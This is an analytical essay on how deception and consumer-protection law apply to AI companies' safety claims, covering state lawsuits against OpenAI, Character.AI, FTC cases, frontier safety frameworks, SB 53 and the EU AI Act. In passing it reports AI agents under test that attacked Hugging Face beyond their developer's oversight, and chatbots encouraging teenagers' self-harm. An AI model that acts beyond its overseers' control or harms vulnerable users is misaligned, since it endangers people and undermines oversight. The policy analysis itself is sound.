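Deleted statements are harder to study than edited ones because someone must have saved the original, so companies probably withdraw claims more often than the known examples show.

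### Does liability reward silence?

Honest companies also have an incentive to promise less. Suppose the messaging app's owner installs a real filter and wants to tell parents that it catches 90 percent of insults. That claim would bring in $1 million a year more than "we care about kindness". But insults change, and his lawyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that a regulator will prove the number wrong and win a $40 million penalty. The expected cost is $2 million a year, so he uses the kindness slogan instead, and parents can't tell his app from one with no filter.

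Large platforms still publicize their child safety work. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety blogs that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024, about 15 per company per year. Governments sued several of these companies during that period. Legal and political pressure may even prompt announcements. Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, just before a House hearing on a child safety bill, and Fairplay thinks the timing was deliberate.

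But the number of announcements doesn't show how much they commit a company to. When the 2026 test found that half of TikTok's features failed, TikTok replied that its teen accounts have "over 50 preset safety features". YouTube replied that 84 percent of parents who had used its supervision tools agreed that the tools gave them confidence. Both statements may be accurate, but neither measures how often a safeguard works. Fairplay makes the same complaint about Meta, which counts the tools it has released but does not publish how well they protect teenagers. Companies may do this because they fear lawsuits, or because a large number of features sounds better than a failure rate.

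One reply to the silence objection is that other people demand assurances. Google required developers in its children's program to confirm that they complied with COPPA, so an app that refused would have lost its place in the program. Advertisers want to know who is watching. YouTube told toy companies that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11" while telling content providers that it had no users under 13, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement*. The FTC quoted the pitch in its complaint. Investors ask questions too, and Meta's settlement with the states leaves shareholders free to sue. But people and companies get only the assurances they have the power to demand, and a single parent has much less power than an advertiser or an app store.

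The law on omissions also helps, because a company that names a product "Teen Accounts" and advertises its protections has already said enough to make some omissions misleading. But that law does little against a company that says almost nothing.

The best reply to this objection is to require companies to disclose information, as COPPA does with privacy notices and Ofcom does by demanding figures. Meta's auditor must report in its public summaries whether Meta followed the auditor's recommendations, however little Meta advertises. But this reply concedes part of the objection, because a disclosure requirement is itself a duty.

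Companies can still influence a disclosure if they choose its terms. Béjar called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that "it allows Meta to define harm", according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). PPC Land reported that the settlement's definition of inappropriate content relies on Meta's own Community Standards. If Meta can narrow those standards during the ten-year term, it could narrow its own legal duty, and the auditor could still truthfully report that it had complied. The first public summary is due in late 2027 at the earliest. Until then, parents will have to rely on Meta's own descriptions and any outside testing.

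## Deception cases over AI products and chatbots

Parents deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT mostly have to take its developer's word for how well the protections work, as they do with Instagram. States have begun to sue AI companies over such assurances, under the same kind of consumer protection law they used against Meta. These cases are harder with chatbots because a chatbot writes a new reply to every message, so it may handle a question responsibly one day and dangerously the next. Instagram's block on messages from strangers, by contrast, should work the same way every time.

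### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately let each state use its own consumer fraud law, and that Nebraska's said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Separate suits also mean that OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same claim.

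Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Texas has also sued both (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and California sued the company in November. More states may follow, since 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI in June (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

The states mostly object to broad reassurances. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious risks (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). The eight states also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, "Built with safety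 in mind," followed by the words "Not so" (Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). California alleges more specifically that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

The table matches each of these with the earlier claim it most resembles.

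| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | Closest earlier claim | How hard it would be to prove false |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Grindr's "designed to create a safe and secure environment", which a court found too general | Very hard, because it describes an intention |
| ChatGPT is safe and suitable for teenagers | NGL's "safe space for teens", which the FTC left out of its charges | Hard, unless the failures are frequent or the company hid them |
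| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | TRUSTe's claim that it recertified companies every year | Easy to find out which tests OpenAI ran, hard to agree on whether they were adequate |
| Experimental models run under constant oversight | TikTok's "Every report that is sent to TikTok is checked" | Fairly easy, from OpenAI's own logs |

California already has good evidence for the last row. It alleges that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If so, the oversight was not constant. But this claim has little to do with children, and it concerns models the public could not use.

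### The evidence and the claims that need no false statement

The states rely heavily on individual tragedies for their claims about ChatGPT itself. Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, or told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. Allegations in other people's lawsuits prove nothing by themselves, but a chatbot leaves a written record of every exchange, so a family may hold better evidence of what the product did than New Mexico's investigators could get from decoy accounts. The families can't supply internal records like those New Mexico found at Meta, which showed how often such things happened and what managers knew. Florida does allege that OpenAI disregarded safety warnings from inside and outside the company, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'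 against OpenAI and its CEO*.

When Bird announced Iowa's suit, she quoted Altman as recently telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. A jury might well dislike that remark, but it fits poorly with a claim of deception, because an executive who openly says bad things will happen is not promising safety. However, the remark came too late to correct anything parents had already read.

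In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. Fortune noted that everything alleged in the eight suits may have happened before then. A later improvement weakens the argument for ordering further changes, but it does not make an earlier statement true. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

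Some of the claims do not depend on what OpenAI said about safety. Arkansas alleges under a state children's privacy law that the company collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. Florida's ten counts include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, which can make a company pay for a dangerous product however careful it was, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. California also alleges public nuisance. If these states win large sums, it will be important to check how much was for false statements, as it was in New Mexico's child safety case against Meta.

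### What Arkansas wants and how OpenAI replied

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, refunds for users, and damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to bar models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they would act in line with human values.

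The last two requests go far beyond correcting a statement. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents could easily order it to stop doing so. To halt research on other models, the judge would need to connect that research to the violation and have a test for when to lift the ban. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model will act in line with human values. New Mexico could not even get a monitor for Meta without saying more clearly what the monitor would measure.

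OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company described its safeguards for teenagers as designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. That claim would be very difficult to disprove, because a safeguard that stopped one harmful reply in a hundred would still reduce exposure.

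OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Both figures may be right, but they don't help much in judging these lawsuits. A small number of unhappy teenagers could talk to the chatbot for hours while the average stayed under 15 minutes.

No court seems to have ruled on the deception claims by early December. In September, Florida asked a judge to halt ChatGPT's development while the state's case continues, and the suits filed since then have barely begun.

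### Character.AI and the safeguards of a failed company

Character.AI, a chatbot service run by Character Technologies, lets people talk to invented personalities, including cartoon characters and some that present themselves as therapists. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her suit included a claim of deceptive practices but relied more on negligence and defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it proceed, and in January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

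Several states began investigating after Garcia sued, and Kentucky filed its own suit in January 2026. By then the company had announced, without a court order, that it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. One could reasonably cite this change as evidence that lawsuits can improve a product without a verdict.

Character.AI then went bankrupt. On the day the eight states sued OpenAI, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They complained that the restrictions on minors were incomplete and voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, and they were concerned about what would happen to users' private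 conversations, many of them about mental health. They asked for protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge a sale.

A company's promise about data can outlast the company, as the Toysmart case showed in 2000. Congress later amended bankruptcy law so that a bankrupt company that promised not to share customers' personal data can generally sell it only if the sale is consistent with that promise, or if a judge approves the sale after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise. No similar rule covers a promise about how a chatbot will treat children.

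Suppose a new owner of Character.AI wants teenagers back because they were among its keenest users. If it let minors use open-ended chat again but left up a help page saying they could not, it would be deceiving parents. If it changed the page the same day, there would probably be no deception case over the new policy, though other laws might still apply. A parent who had allowed the app because of the restriction would have to notice the change.

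A binding order would have offered more protection. The order against Musical.ly still bound TikTok. The 40 attorneys general had no such order against Character.AI, so they had to ask for protections as part of the sale. A sale is a good time to ask because the buyer usually wants a judge's approval and a clean start. But each condition may lower the price, leaving less for the creditors, who can include people the company has harmed.

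Bankruptcy also weakens the threat of a penalty, because a large fine does little to deter a company that cannot pay its debts, and a state trying to collect one would compete with other creditors. Many AI startups lose money for years, so a safeguard that depends on fear of future penalties may be weakest when the company is desperate for users.

### What the FTC treats as a false AI claim

The FTC has brought a series of cases over exaggerated claims about AI, and some of these cases involve more precise statements than those in the OpenAI suits. In November 2024 it sued Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners that it says use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. Schools made up about half of its business. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore everyday belongings. In October 2022 a scanner at one school missed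 a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After staff increased the sensitivity, about half of all alarms were false.

That incident shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. A scanner could catch every knife by sounding an alarm for everyone, or avoid delaying any child with a laptop by never sounding at all. A chatbot's developer faces a similar tradeoff. Making the chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad would protect some teenagers but leave others without the help they wanted.

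Evolv settled without paying any money. A court order barred it from making further misrepresentations about its scanners, and it had to let certain schools cancel contracts that generally locked them in for several years. The right to cancel was useful to a school that had signed a long contract because of a false claim, but it would not help the parents of a ChatGPT user, who can already cancel at any time.

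The agency continued to bring such cases after Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That April it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. Guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced sample, so there was no need to argue about how much error a reasonable customer would expect.

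Ferguson's FTC has been less willing to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might do. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that could turn a few words into a product review containing details the user had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of these reviews. It charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive and with an unfair practice, but did not accuse it of lying to its own customers. The settlement banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak, the commissioners who had reservations about part of the NGL case, dissented, partly because an honest customer could also use the tool to draft a review.

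In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the agency concluded that the original complaint did not show a violation of the law. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau objected to condemning a technology just because someone could misuse it.

The FTC therefore seems to distinguish between what a company says about its product and what others might do with it. On that view, a complaint that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's protections would be acceptable, like the case against Evolv. A complaint that ChatGPT can help a criminal plan an attack would be more like the Rytr case, unless OpenAI had said that it couldn't. The distinction works less well when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, because nobody is using the product to harm someone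 else. Bringing such a case would be consistent with the Rytr decision, but the FTC might have to allege unfairness rather than deception if the company had said nothing false.

Rytr's experience also shows how easily an order can be canceled. The FTC had issued the order itself, so later commissioners could cancel it with a vote. TikTok's order came from a court, and only a judge could lift it. An AI developer's rivals and customers should have more confidence in a safeguard when only a judge can lift the order requiring it.

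### When "we have safeguards" becomes false

Under deception law, a claim like "we have safeguards" is judged by what a reasonable parent would understand it to mean, not by its literal meaning, which any chatbot with one working filter would satisfy. Most parents would probably expect the chatbot to respond properly when a child is in danger, at least most of the time. Whether a chatbot meets that expectation depends on which conversations are counted.

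Suppose teenagers have a million conversations with a chatbot in one day. A thousand of these involve self-harm, and in 200 of those the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The developer could truthfully say that 99.98 percent of conversations contained no dangerous advice about self-harm. But the safeguard failed in one in five of the conversations where it was needed. An advertisement that gave only the first figure would be a half-truth, and much more misleading than NGL's line about "team NGL".

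It also matters whether the developer counts replies or conversations. If 1 percent of a chatbot's replies to a distressed teenager are unsafe, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 100 replies is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

So "99 percent of replies are safe" could be accurate even if most long conversations contained an unsafe reply. Real replies are not independent, because a chatbot that has started to agree with a user's delusion may keep agreeing. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer but worse conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, the kind a lonely teenager is most likely to have.

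Even honest figures are easy to misread. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91 percent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen especially difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in real use was probably lower than 9 percent, and some of the failures may have been minor. Multiplying the two figures, which suggests that the model failed about 100,000 people a week, would therefore probably give too high a number. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rate without OpenAI's logs.

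A regulator can disprove a specific numerical claim with relatively few tests. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard works 99 percent of the time, and a tester sees five failures in 100 independent conversations. If the claim were true, a result that bad would turn up only about once in 300 such rounds of testing. Confirming that a safeguard is good takes more tests, since a tester who sees no failures in 100 conversations can only be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. The tester must also choose conversations of the kind the claim covers and record which version of the model produced them, because the developer may replace it a month later.

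How much failure makes a claim false depends on its wording. "Our chatbot never discusses suicide methods with minors" is false after one such conversation. A claim that safeguards work 98 percent of the time is false if they fail more than 2 percent of the time. "We have safeguards" specifies no failure rate, so any percentage a judge picked would be somewhat arbitrary.

Two comparisons would be more useful than a fixed percentage. The first is how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice with its safeguards and without them. If the rates are almost the same, the claim is false in any ordinary sense. The second is what the developer told parents and what its own tests had found. If a developer knew its safeguard failed in one in five conversations about suicide but advertised only that the safeguard existed, it would have left out something almost any parent would want to know.

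Developers could object that the second comparison punishes them for testing. The FTC's substantiation doctrine partly answers this, because a company that had never tested its safeguards would have no reasonable basis for claiming they work. OpenAI is also right that no system can be perfect, and nobody accuses a carmaker of lying about airbags whenever a passenger dies in a crash. But carmakers must pass standard crash tests, whereas a chatbot developer can usually choose its own test and how to describe the result.

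In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate, meaning serious invented statements, of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, but the settlement does not set an acceptable error rate. A chatbot developer under the same duty could still say only "we have safeguards", but if it advertised that its safeguards were 99 percent successful, it would have to tell parents whether that meant 99 percent of replies or 99 percent of children.

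## Frontier AI safety frameworks as enforceable statements

In published frontier safety frameworks, AI developers also make promises about dangers much larger than a chatbot's bad advice, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Few parents will read these frameworks, but they contain some of the most detailed safety statements in the industry. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to them.

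### What the developers promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have done so. Most tie their protections to capability thresholds, but how firmly they commit themselves varies widely, both between companies and within a single document.

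Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, includes a firm commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that outsiders can easily check: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." It also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Its promises about the models themselves are more cautious. It lists measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.

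If a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability in a field such as cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, so this commitment now applies. It is less demanding than it sounds because OpenAI writes the standard itself. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

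In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". This is only a statement of intent, so Google could tell nobody and still say that it had aimed to. It promises more firmly that a release may go ahead only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. But Google decides what is acceptable, and it only recommends the security levels it lists.

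xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, used numbers in its August 2025 framework. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. A regulator could test both claims fairly easily, although a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

### How the promises have changed

The three largest developers revised their frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind (2025) explained their changes in announcements, and OpenAI gave its latest reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The table lists the main changes.

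| Date | Developer | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed the release of "High" capability models with sufficient safeguards; stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Stronger models and more frequent releases; persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer required its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk |
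| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened its definitions of critical abilities | To identify the threats that need the strictest governance |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | Ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower thresholds and recommended stronger security | To address significant risks before they become severe |
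| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite | More capable models and the attack on Hugging Face |

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy matters most for enforcement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now has a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will weaken their commitments too. Deception law rewards this honesty but does not address the loss of the commitment.

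Not every revision weakened a promise. In April 2026, Google recommended tighter security, and Anthropic let a trust that helps oversee the company demand outside reviews of its risk reports. The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard. Its reason may have been sound, but a company facing a deadline isn't a neutral judge of whether the requirement was too strict.

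OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress when the company disclosed that Astra might have reached that level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called structured, evidence-based arguments for a model's safety "an aspirational north star", so it would be hard to accuse the company of breaking a promise to produce them.

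### Whether deception law reaches the frameworks

To bring a deception case, the FTC would need consumers whom a framework could mislead. Researchers, officials and journalists read these documents, but mostly not to decide whether to buy a chatbot. Business customers are better candidates. The FTC acted for schools in the Evolv case, and a hospital might ask for a developer's framework before signing a contract. But the hospital's lawyers would read it more carefully than a parent would, and they would notice hedges such as "aim" and "recommend".

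Even careful readers can mistake a recommendation for a promise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, says the company "commits to a higher security standard", although Google kept the right to accept a lower one if it judged that adequate. Most people will see only a short description. On its website, Google DeepMind says the framework's protocols "ensure" that its best models are dependable, properly tested and in line with human values. That claim is stronger than the framework itself, in which Google admits that its assessments involve subjective judgment. Since qualifications in the fine print may not correct a misleading headline claim, a regulator would do better to start with the website.

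The statement must also be likely to affect a buyer's choice. The FTC presumes that safety claims meet this test, but a developer could reply that catastrophic risk has little to do with buying its product. Someone who uses Claude to edit letters is in no more danger from a biological weapon than a neighbor who doesn't. Buyers also rarely read long documents. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the license agreement.

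A customer could prefer an AI developer that takes care not to endanger strangers, just as some of Nike's customers cared about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a man sue Nike over its public statements about those conditions, even though they made no difference to how the shoes fit. The court decided only that the statements could count as commercial speech, and Nike later settled, so nobody proved that the statements had affected sales. Customers would probably not care about every breach of an AI developer's commitments. For example, Anthropic (2026) still lists its 2024 admission that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which is unlikely to have lost it a sale.

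A promise can be deceptive when it is made or become deceptive later. Suppose a developer announces in January that outside experts will test every major model before release, and in June it releases one that they have not tested. If its managers never meant to hire the experts, the announcement was deceptive in January. The law professors Ayres and Klass (2005) argue in *Insincere Promises* that anyone who makes a promise also represents that they intend to keep it. If the managers meant the promise but canceled the tests in May and left it on the website, they misled new readers from May onward. If they replaced it with a clear notice the day they canceled the tests, the June release would probably not support a deception case.

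A regulator would need the managers' messages to prove the January version, but only the web page and the canceled contract to prove the May one. The FTC made the easier kind of case against Toysmart, and did not try to show that the company was already planning to sell its customer list when it promised not to.

The three largest developers all expect to revise their frameworks. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", so a reader can't reasonably expect every promise in it to last. But a developer must still keep a promise until it revises it. Anthropic also commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. If it secretly stopped following a promise in the current version, it would break this commitment as well as that promise.

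A company may also be unable to apply a revision to people who relied on the old wording. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, told parents that it would not share their personal information without consent. It then rented that information, including children's ages, to marketers and rewrote its policy afterwards. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. The closest AI equivalent might be a business that had built a product around a model because of its developer's safety promise and could not easily switch. An ordinary chatbot user has a weaker complaint because they can leave.

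Legal scholars give some support to both sides. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC began by holding companies to their written privacy promises and gradually built its settlements into a body of law that also protects what consumers reasonably expect. Safety frameworks could develop the same way, with practices that are now voluntary later becoming the minimum. The research by Bakos and colleagues supports the other side, because it is hard to say that consumers expect what a document promises if they have never read it.

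Courts have also resisted treating statements of corporate values as guarantees. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit refused to let shareholders sue Hewlett-Packard over an ethics code that its chief executive had allegedly violated, because it considered such codes inherently aspirational. A developer would argue that its framework is aspirational too. Some safety advocates partly agree. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI mostly did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

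A deception case against an AI developer could probably succeed over a missing report or an invented test. The developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable matters most to everyone else, but a case over that judgment would probably fail unless internal messages showed that the developer did not believe it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, avoids several of these problems. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier one the governor had vetoed.

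| Provision | What the law requires | Statement or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. | A duty to make statements and then keep to them |
| False statements | No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not make one about whether they follow their framework. | Statement |
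| Transparency reports | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in it. | Duty |
| Internal use | Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. | Duty |
| Incident reports | Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | Duty |
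| Whistleblowers | Developers may not punish employees responsible for safety incidents who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel. | Duty |
| Penalties | Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, from large developers. | Both |

The requirement to follow the framework is the biggest change. California does not have to show that a customer read the document or that it affected a purchase. A company violates the requirement by breaking a promise in the framework, even if the promise was sincere when the company made it.

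Each company still writes its own framework, and the largest can put their boldest promises outside the one the law requires. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI also published a second document in May 2026, and says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

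OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53, defines its top tier for cyberattacks almost the same way the Preparedness Framework defines its Critical level. But the instruction to halt development at that level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. In the SB 53 document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. California could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. OpenAI would reply that it labeled only one of them as its framework under the law.

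A company may have good reasons for keeping two documents. It may want to set goals that it isn't sure it can reach, and it will set fewer of them if each miss could lead to a penalty. Legal definitions may also not suit its planning. For example, OpenAI's legal document covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while its Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

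California's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary document. If Anthropic announced that it had completed an outside review when it hadn't, California could act even though the promise of a review was voluntary. The ban is weaker than the FTC's in one respect, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, while an honest mistake can still be deceptive under section 5.

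SB 53 also does little about the harms in the cases against OpenAI and Character.AI, because it defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Separate cases of a chatbot encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would not qualify, however many there were. Parents would have to rely on ordinary consumer protection law and on rules written for chatbots.

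Before the law took effect, Anthropic said the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason. Customers, employees and legislators would at least know about the change, whereas a parent would not know if Character.AI's next owner edited a help page.

### New York and the European Union

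A second state law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that made it similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state is setting up an office to oversee these developers, and the attorney general can sue them over missing reports or false statements.

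The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have escaped that duty by promising less, but the agreed changes removed the ban. The final law, like California's, mostly requires developers to describe their own precautions.

The European Union relies more on duties. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. It can also fine a company that answers its questions with incorrect or misleading information, much as Ofcom fined TikTok and Fenix.

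A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, carry it out, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it uses for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore compare what OpenAI tells the public with what it tells regulators.

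The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also covers voluntary codes. A company can mislead consumers by breaking a code it has said it will follow, but only if the commitment is "firm" and verifiable, not merely aspirational, and the breach is likely to affect a purchase. It is unclear whether the directive covers the AI code, and it probably doesn't cover a framework that one company wrote for itself. But the test of a firm and verifiable commitment fits the frameworks well. Anthropic's schedule for risk reports would pass it, while Google's aim to inform governments would not.

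### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

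California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Warnings from AI company leaders would undermine a fraud claim, because an executive who says his product might end civilization has acknowledged the danger. They better support an argument that exposing the public to a risk the companies recognize is unfair. The strongest form of that argument would apply even to a developer that had never published a framework, so it depends on a duty rather than a false statement. If the argument succeeded because of the warnings, executives would have a reason to stop giving them.

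The nonprofits may have trouble showing they are entitled to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organization could qualify by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or restitution under the law, but not damages.

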